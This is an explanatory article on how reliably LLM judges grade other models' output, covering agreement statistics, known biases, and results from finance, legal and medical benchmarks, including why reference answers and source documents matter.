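# Where LLM judges fail: expert facts, creative quality and adversarial safety tests

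## What an LLM judge is and how its reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades a piece of writing, usually another model's, and returns a score, a choice or a label. The model whose output it grades is called the generator. Developers use judges to compare models, label data and supply feedback during training, mainly because expert human ratings are slow and expensive. How reliable the verdicts are depends heavily on the task. On everyday chat questions, good judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. There is much less reason to trust them on expert facts, creative writing and responses produced under adversarial attack.

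### Forms of judging

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidate texts and returns a result R. With one candidate, the result is usually a score. With two or more, it is a ranking or a selection.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for both single-score and pairwise judging. The single-score prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and end with a score from 1 to 10. The pairwise prompt lists the same qualities but has the judge compare two answers and pick a winner or declare a tie. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scoring avoids this problem,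 but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

A rubric breaks the overall question into a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. For example, in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave their judges four separate prompts for every news summary, on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Each prompt defined its criterion and described what each score from 1 to 5 should look like.

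Sometimes the judge also receives a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with the response. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) did this with trivia questions. The judge compared each response with a list of accepted answers and output one word, "correct" or "incorrect". This is much easier than grading without a reference, because the judge doesn't have to supply the correct answer itself. In safety testing, the judge usually assigns a label too, "harmful" or "harmless", according to a written policy.

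A judge's verdict can depend on whether it scores responses or compares them in pairs. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 Meta model, do both, and the scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% of cases. Part of the conflict comes from the coarse five-point scale, on which two responses can both score 4 even though the judge picks a winner when comparing them. A finer scale, with each score weighted by the probability the model assigned to it, reduced these conflicts to 15% of cases. The comparisons also broke transitivity in about 15% of the small sets of responses tested, for example when the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

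All of these are prompted judges, general-purpose models that follow grading instructions. A reward model is instead trained on human preferences, and its standard comes from that data. Because a reward model scores each response independently, *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, treats the response with the higher score as the one the model prefers. A safety classifier is usually a small model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text. People also fine-tune general models to act as judges, so these categories overlap, but the distinction matters for fixing errors. Anyone can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, while fixing a gap in a classifier's training data requires new data.

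### The 2023 result and how it spread

Researchers were already grading chatbots with language models when Zheng and colleagues ran the first systematic study of the practice. They built two sources of human judgements. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six models answered these questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same pairs.

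On first-turn questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The common claim that LLM judges match human agreement comes from these results.

The 85% figure covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons. In the others, at least one judge called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which the study also counted as a tie. Many of the 859 were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. Agreement was around 70% for closely matched models and approached 100% for very unequal ones.

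The figure for agreement between humans is also a flawed comparison, because a judge can beat it without being better than any human. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, yet a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues computed a fairer upper limit, the agreement between individual labellers and the majority vote, which was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 fell 5 points short of the first limit and 15 points short of the second.

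The paper acknowledged that it largely neglected safety and that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. It expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a modified prompt, and the field more or less proceeded on that assumption. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, trace the wider adoption of judges to early studies of this kind, which showed correlations with human ratings on a few public benchmarks. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that an agreement figure is typically the only justification given when a judge replaces human raters.

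Researchers often use an LLM judge without measuring its reliability. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. In those that did, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, so agreement with people on overall quality is poor evidence of agreement on specific qualities.

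LLM judges also have biases that show up across tasks. The best known is position bias. When Zheng and colleagues (2023) presented two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Judges can also prefer longer answers. When the researchers padded 23 answers by restating the lists they contained, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9%. A third bias, self-preference, is a judge's tendency to favour its own output or text that resembles it, but the study had too little data to determine whether these judges had it. Those judges are long outdated, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight newer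 judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, still tests for both position and length bias.

### Measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate a judge's reliability. If experts consider 95 of 100 answers acceptable and 5 wrong, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with them 95% of the time while missing all 5 errors.

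Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement rate and C is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. Multiplying the two sides' rates for each verdict and adding the products gives C. The judge accepts 100% of answers and the experts accept 95%, so C = (1.00 × 0.95) + (0 × 0.05) = 0.95. A is also 0.95, so kappa is 0, which means agreement is no better than chance, while perfect agreement would give 1.

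A second judge might flag eight answers as wrong. Four of them are among the five real errors, and the other four are good answers. This judge would also agree with the experts on 95 of the 100 answers, but C would fall to (0.92 × 0.95) + (0.08 × 0.05) = 0.878, and kappa would rise to 0.59.

| | Accepts everything | Flags eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
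| Missed errors | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Precision of flags | undefined (no flags) | 50% |

Precision, in the last row, is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that humans confirm. A verdict is positive when the judge reports finding what it was looking for, which is an error in this case and a harmful response in a safety test. Precision does not count the errors a judge misses, so a second measure is needed for those.

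Some researchers criticize kappa or use related measures instead. Thakur and colleagues replaced it with Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled verdicts. Haldar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which can also handle ordered scales. Both are interpreted much like kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

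Raw and corrected agreement also differ in real data. Thakur and colleagues had judges grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with reference answers supplied. Llama-3 8B, one of the judges, agreed with humans on well over 80% of items, but its pi was only 0.59. Some judges agreed with humans on more than 90% of items and still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one.

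When the goal is to find the best model, the order in which a judge ranks the models may matter more than its individual verdicts. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. In the trivia study, Mistral 7B had a mediocre pi of 0.66, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. A simple program that searched each response for the reference answer did about as well, at 0.99. A judge that is too strict with every model can still rank them correctly. That is enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is safe to act on.

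These numbers mean little without the expert ceiling, which is how closely qualified humans agree with one another on the same task. On the trivia questions, agreement was nearly perfect, with individual graders matching the majority vote at a pi of 0.96. The best judge scored 8 points lower. The ceiling is much lower for most questions of quality.

### With whom a judge should agree

"Agreement with humans" can mean agreement with experts or with crowd workers. The 2021 benchmark SummEval allows a direct test of the difference because three summarisation experts and five crowd workers recruited online rated the same 1,600 news summaries on the same four criteria. Haldar and colleagues compared both groups with two LLM judges, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha against the experts' median rating. The researchers calculated the ceiling by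 scoring each expert against the median of the other two.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | Expert ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

On coherence, consistency and relevance, the judges were far closer to the experts than the crowd workers were. The ceiling also changes how the judges' own numbers read. Gemma's 0.47 on relevance looks weaker than its 0.65 on consistency, but the experts barely agreed on relevance themselves, so there was little more for a judge to match. (The ceiling is a slight underestimate, since a median of two raters is noisier than a median of three.)

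Fluency is the exception. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them 86% of the time. Gemma matched them on 13% and Qwen on 25%, and most of the mismatches were scores that were too low. Their rank correlations with the experts were still modestly positive, at 0.25 and 0.30, which suggests that they ordered the summaries somewhat as the experts did but applied the scale wrongly. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it included an instruction to penalise formatting problems and the SummEval summaries are all in lower case.

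Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared an LLM judge's scores separately with those of an expert panel and a crowd panel. Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the criterion, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd. Going from the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family to one 64 times larger raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but did not improve the correlation with the crowd.

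The crowd ratings were consistent, with one worker's scores correlating with the average of the other four at more than 0.6. However, they varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, whereas expert scores did vary with the system. Chehbouni and colleagues, using terms from measurement theory, call a measure reliable if it gives stable results and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. By these definitions, the crowd ratings were reliable but barely valid as a way to compare summarisation systems.

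The two studies use the same dataset, so neither independently confirms the other. The panels also worked under different rules. The experts rated twice, and the second time they could see their colleagues' first scores. Their agreement with one another rose from 0.41 to 0.71. This probably raises the ceiling on agreement with the expert panel, so expertise may not explain the whole gap between the panels. Narayanan states that the data show the panels are not interchangeable, but do not show which one is right.

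The choice of panel should depend on what the verdict is for. A judge that predicts which reply users will like should agree with users, but a judge of medical answers should agree with clinicians, because a layperson may not notice dangerous advice. The graduate students who voted on MT-Bench were a reasonable panel for general chat, but their votes are not evidence about the quality of clinical advice.

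### Three conditions for sound judging

The first condition is that the judge can tell whether the content is right. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 write its own solution first and then gave it that solution as a reference answer, the failures fell to 3. This fix depends on the judge being able to produce a correct solution, which is a lot to assume in medicine, law or finance.

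Measuring agreement also requires a standard to compare the judge with. Trivia questions have correct answers, but a short story may have no agreed measure of quality. If qualified readers disagree about a story, any agreement figure is limited evidence of the judge's reliability, because a judge that closely matches one panel may simply share that panel's taste.

The last condition is that the material being judged resembles the material people used to validate the judge. Researchers call a mismatch between them "distribution shift". The 2023 votes compared ordinary replies from chat assistants. Attackers trying to get harmful output from a model write unusual requests, which often produce unusual responses. A judge's agreement rate on ordinary replies cannot be assumed to hold for this material until someone has labelled a sample and checked.

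## Grading factual claims the judge cannot check

The argument against trusting a judge on specialist questions when it has no reference answer has three steps:

1. Without a reference, a judge can assess a claim only from what it knows or can work out.
2. On specialist questions, judges often lack the necessary knowledge.
3. A judge that lacks the knowledge usually gives a verdict anyway. All it has left to go on is how the answer reads, and a model's wrong answers tend to be as fluent, detailed and confident as its right ones.

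If all of this holds, judges will mostly err by accepting wrong answers, especially on the questions where users most need a check. The argument does not apply to problems that any reader can see in the answer itself. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges without references were unreliable at spotting problems in financial advice but better at spotting overt harms such as violence.

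### Finance questions with expert labels

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether judging depends on knowing the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, arranged as 80 two-turn conversations, and a worked answer to each question. In one conversation, the first question is how the accounting standard IFRS 16 treats short-term and low-value leases, and the second is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench for more general material.

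Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. The same professionals marked the responses to the finance questions. They had the worked answers and failed a response if any part of it was wrong. The researchers excluded the 14% of cases on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human-written one. The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers knew which ones each judge could answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts for marking single responses correct or incorrect.

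| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

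Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it could not answer, although Yi's drop is within the margin of error. Such questions were common in the finance set, where GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model and the strongest of the five judges, answered 68% correctly and the others between 36% and 52%. Current models would presumably answer more, which would reduce the problem, but there would still be questions they could not answer.

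The human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same responses, which is good evidence that the questions a model cannot answer are not simply harder to grade. Comparing the two halves of the table is less reliable, because kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong responses in each. GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly, so knowing the answer was not enough to grade well.

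GPT-4 graded MT-Bench maths questions better when it wrote its own solution first, but the same method made GPT-4o worse at picking the correct response from a pair on questions it could not answer, lowering kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had supplied for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

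The correctness of the reference matters most. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with expert-verified GPT-4o references. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with human-edited references that looked right but contained an error. So a subtly wrong reference is worse than none, and checking a model's reference may be nearly as good as writing one from scratch.

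The annotators used the same reference answers that the judges later received. Some of their agreement therefore comes from following the same answer key, and a mistake in the key would not show up as disagreement. Even so, the benefit of giving judges a reference is large. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models with a reference could accurately judge answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly.

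### What judges do when they lack the knowledge

LLM judges tend to accept factual claims they cannot check. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, though the share was typically lower. A subset of human labels generally supported the new verdicts.

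*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 general prompts and found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone.

It is harder to show that fluency and tone cause the generosity. In tests with the EMBER benchmark, judges sometimes marked down correct answers containing hedges such as "I think" or "probably", which suggests that tone matters. Two medical benchmarks give further evidence by testing whether models can tell correct answers from fabricated ones.

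In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 biomedical questions and had a model write a plausible wrong answer to each. A wrong answer normally had to fool at least one of three smaller models, and it counted as hard if it fooled all three. The results use F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real fabrications that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

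GPT-4o scored 0.74 overall without supporting text. The best F1 any model reached on hard items was 0.625, which is lower than the 0.67 a model would get by flagging every answer on a test where half are fabricated. General models did better than models fine-tuned for medicine.

Test suites such as *Medmarks* (2026) still include MedHallu, but its scores are hard to interpret. Its items were selected because they fool models, which makes detection look worse than it would be on ordinary errors. Of the wrong answers, 76% are based on a misreading of the question and only 0.5% on invented evidence. Scores can also be too high, because people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a detector can do well by recognising the writing style.

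In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this shortcut. A classifier using only surface features separated MedHallu's correct and fabricated answers with 80 to 88% accuracy. To remove the shortcut, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers in its own style and then make a second version with one factual detail changed. The change might be to a drug name or a dose, or from "with" head injuries to "without". On the resulting 646 pairs, surface features no longer separated correct from fabricated answers, with accuracy between 31 and 56%.

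The judges' scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for fabricated ones. Giving every answer the same label scores 33%. With no evidence passage, GPT-4o scored 60% after seeing five worked examples. A simple judging prompt scored 47%, and BioMistral, a model fine-tuned on medical text, scored 34%. Three biomedically trained annotators, who could consult a retrieved snippet, scored 53% on a sample of 120 pairs.

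This result is consistent with the idea that judges rely on style, but does not prove it. The researchers kept only fabrications that an LLM judge had preferred to the correct answer. Their review confirmed 86% of a sample as real errors, so some labels are doubtful. The annotators' score also suggests that nobody does well at this task by reading alone.

### How references change the errors

A judge can become too strict when it has a reference answer. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 real questions about South Korean fire-safety law, with the National Fire Agency's official answers. GPT-4o compared models' answers with the official ones and graded them correct or incorrect. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's own answers. The table gives the share of answers in each combination of verdicts.

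| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge accepted 62.1% and the humans 72.0%, so chance agreement is C = (0.621 × 0.720) + (0.379 × 0.280) = 0.553. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. Kappa between the two humans was 0.88.

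The judge rejected 15% of the answers that humans called correct, but accepted only about 3% of those they called incorrect. Many official answers were short, and GPT-4o tended to reject responses that gave more detail. It also rejected some that were consistent with the official answer but less complete. The incorrect answers it accepted included generic ones that did not name the responsible authority.

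GPT-4o was grading its own answers, and the human raters relied on the official text rather than legal training. The study also did not test the judge without the official answer, so the claim that references make judges stricter rests partly on other work. Krumdick and colleagues' findings support that claim, since wrong references made judges reject many correct responses but accept few incorrect ones.

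Strictness does the most harm when a question has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a reference helped on questions with a single answer but hurt on news summaries. Placing a correct reference summary beside the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A legal explanation falls between these cases because its conclusion may be fixed while its wording and level of detail can vary.

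A judge may also fail to grade by its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four question sets with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference supplied. On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-4o followed the original references 98.5% of the time. The rate fell to 49.8% when the references were random wrong answers of the same type, and to 77.1% when they were more plausible wrong answers. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. These failures almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's existing beliefs.

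Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the weakness, but their table suggests that some newer models have mostly overcome it. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. On SciQ with random replacements, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. *Task Matters* (2026) also found that a model's evaluations are biased when the supplied text conflicts with its memory.

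A correct reference answer can contradict a judge's outdated knowledge. South Korea replaced its fire-safety code in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that models trained on earlier text often give the obsolete standards. A judge relying on those standards could reject an answer that correctly gives the current ones.

Developers can test whether a judge is using its reference. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, has its judges grade three control texts for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. High marks for the wrong case's solution would show that a judge rewards legal-sounding prose.

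### Confidence as a warning sign

If judges could recognise the limits of their knowledge, developers could send doubtful cases to people, and there is some sign that they can. Pandit and colleagues found that a "not sure" option improved precision on MedHallu, and that combining it with supplied medical knowledge raised precision and F1 by up to 38% relative to the baseline. However, precision can rise simply because a model declines to judge the hardest cases, so the figure is easier to interpret when the share of declined cases is known.

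Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer when evidence is missing. Chae and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that need two linked legal provisions, then withheld one of them. This made "Cannot be determined" the right choice, and the instructions said to select it if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, while four open-weight models chose it 43 to 54% of the time. Further training on legal text made the two Qwen3 models more accurate when they had both provisions but less likely to decline when one was missing. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but a developer who trains a specialist judge could face the same trade-off.

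Judges can also be wrong when they are highly confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised grading model made with high confidence on a mix of rubric-based tasks. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three general LLM judges was the same wrong answer, so asking more judges would have caught few of these errors.

None of these results shows how often a judge is right when it reports, say, 90% confidence in a medical or legal verdict. Until someone has measured that for the particular judge and subject, the judge's stated confidence is a weak reason to skip expert review.

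### Is checking easier than answering?

The main objection to this argument is that a judge only has to check an answer, not produce one. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. If grading facts worked the same way, a judge could reliably grade answers to questions it could not answer itself.

The objection is right where the judge has a procedure for checking the answer, such as substituting a solution into an equation, running code against tests, or comparing a quotation with its source. Recalled facts usually come with no such procedure. A judge that does not already know the correct dose of a drug has little way to tell whether "40 mg" is right.

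Many professional questions mix claims a judge can check with claims it cannot. In the IFRS 16 example, the worked answer spreads $21,000 of lease payments over two years, allocates $7,875 to the first nine months, and subtracts the $3,000 already paid, leaving $4,875 to accrue. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but the method is right only if the lease qualifies for simplified treatment, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

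A judge may fail to check a claim even when it can, as when GPT-4 misjudged answers to MT-Bench maths problems it could solve. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave two models a passage as their only source of information, so they needed no outside knowledge. Each model answered questions about the passage, then judged its own answers. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps.

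Bandyopadhyay's explanation is that the models gave the passage three to five times less attention (a measure of how heavily a model weights each part of its input) when judging and hardly used the candidate answer. Training the models to answer better made them accept too many answers as judges. The experiment covers only self-judgement. A different judge might do better, because a model that misread a passage once may well misread it again.

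### Judges with documents

A source document lets the judge compare a claim with a text instead of relying on memory. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. One of their benchmarks, LLM-AggreFact, labels whether a source supports each claim. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag, so chance is 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so even the cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it.

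In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious reply in three separate runs. Once it also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

This comparison probably overstates how much documents help with facts in general, because a judge cannot know whether a source supports a claim without seeing the source, however much it knows about the subject. The result is still useful in practice, since giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. When a question-answering system revised its answers on the advice of a judge that lacked the source, the answers got worse.

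A judge needs the right document to check a claim. On MedFabric, a strong model's macro F1 rose to 91% with the correct passage. With a wrong passage, it graded answers against that passage and its score fell to about 35%, well below its score with no passage. Results from benchmarks that always supply the correct passage are therefore a best case. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.915 for a detector on HaluEval, a general benchmark with a supplied knowledge source, but warns that detectors trained on general material often fail in specialist fields.

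Finding the right passage is especially difficult in law, where one provision often depends on another. In the Korean study, someone asked whether an open corridor counts towards floor area when deciding if a storey is legally "windowless". The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but leaves the method of measuring its area to a building decree. The building decree is worded quite differently, so a search based on the question finds it less easily. The best search method that Chae and colleagues tried, even after training on legal questions, placed only 58% of the relevant provisions in its top ten results, so a judge relying on it would often be missing part of the law.

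Kwok and colleagues tested a simple safeguard that measures how closely the retrieved passage matches the question and withholds a verdict when the match is poor. This raised macro F1 from 61% to 74% without retraining. People still have to review the cases left without a verdict, so part of the improvement comes from leaving the hardest cases to them.

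## Agreement with clinicians on medical answers

Two reviews of studies comparing LLM judges with medical experts report different ranges of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found agreement rates from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks but only 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the studies gave judges different tasks and measured agreement in different ways.

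### Why the figures differ

LLM judges do best when the question is already narrow. The 0.96 figure comes from a group of four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. A judge that checked 13,290 statements in accounts of hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of them. On mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective, agreement was 73%.

Judging medical answers is not always difficult, even when the medicine is. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a judge of diagnostic accuracy agreed with a physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. Most of the disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, as with "pneumonia" and "possible lung infection or tumor progression". Deciding whether two diagnoses match takes much less clinical judgement than deciding whether a treatment plan is safe. *Development and Clinical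 Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) also reports close agreement with physicians, on a structured classification of answers to patients' questions about procedures, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence that the judge could replace a physician.

The reviews also mix measures. The lower end of the 0.47 to 0.71 range matches an intraclass correlation from MedHELM, a suite of medical tests, and the upper end matches a macro F1 from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, so the range does not appear to be one of agreement rates. An intraclass correlation is high when scores differ because of the responses rather than the raters. Like Cohen's kappa, both measures are often lower than an agreement rate on the same data. The gap between 0.93 and 0.47 therefore exaggerates how much worse judges do on hard tasks. The second review also gives a wider range for diagnostic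 reasoning, from 0.47 to 0.90.

A third difference is whom the judge has to agree with. Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge that matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a weak test, because either answer passes if experts split on a yes-or-no question.

The median of 0.83 is also based on only 13 of the 134 studies in that review. Many studies never check the judge properly. In the other review, 13 of 49 studies involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three.

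### Judging whether an answer is complete

A medical answer can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks about itching on her hands and feet, and a chatbot suggests moisturiser and warm baths. The advice may be accurate, but it omits cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition that can cause stillbirth. The patient has no way to notice the omission, and a judge can notice it only by working out what the answer should have included.

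DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether judges can do this. They used two datasets:

- **MedExpert** has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with answers from five models. Clinicians listed the omissions in each of the 540 answers and rated their severity. An answer counted as incomplete if any omission was moderate or worse.
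- **HealthBench** has synthetic health conversations, with criteria from physicians for what a good answer should contain. The researchers used 1,281 single-question conversations with laypeople. An answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of its criteria.

Physicians wrote the criteria for the HealthBench labels, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them, so the labels are less direct than the term "clinician verdict" suggests. The answers were the benchmark's own "ideal" ones, yet 77% were labeled incomplete. An "incomplete" label is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a clinician's finding of a moderate or severe omission.

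The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini. OpenBioLLM-70B has extra biomedical training, and GPT-5 Mini is a smaller OpenAI model from 2025. Each judge used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question. The researchers also tried both scales with worked examples in the prompt.

Their main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table leaves out the checklist on HealthBench, for reasons given below. The last row is calculated from the share of incomplete answers.

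| | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers | 34% | 77% |
| AUC, all judges and prompts | 0.49–0.56 | 0.50–0.66 |
| Best F1 for finding incomplete answers | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| F1 from flagging every answer | 0.51 | 0.87 |

An F1 of 0.83 is lower than the score from flagging every answer. Even with the judges' help, clinicians would have to read 90 to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. On MedExpert, that means reading about 490 of the 540 answers, roughly as many as if they picked answers at random.

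Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly made judges flag more answers. On HealthBench with the three-point scale, Llama caught 47% of incomplete answers with examples, up from 4% without them. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Biomedical training did not help either, as OpenBioLLM never scored above 0.59.

AUC was much higher in one condition, between 0.85 and 0.93, when judges applied the physicians' own HealthBench criteria. DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result because GPT-4.1 had produced the labels by applying those same criteria, so the comparison was largely between one model and another. The result still suggests that models apply a given list of criteria in similar ways, and that much of the difficulty is in deciding which criteria to include.

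### The right verdict on the wrong grounds

In one case, a user asked about weightlifting during pregnancy. The clinician and the judge both found the chatbot's answer incomplete, with completeness scores of 50% and 60%. Any measure that compares verdicts would count this as agreement.

The clinician was concerned that the answer did not warn against lifting weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge did not mention this. It criticized the answer for not saying when to stop exercising and seek care, for example because of painful contractions, and for not listing conditions such as preeclampsia that could make weightlifting unsafe.

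The mismatch does little harm if the verdict only decides whether a clinician reads the answer, because the clinician can find the real problem. It matters more if a developer uses the judge's explanation to revise the answer automatically. The new version would have more warnings and might well score higher with the same judge, but it would still not mention falling weights.

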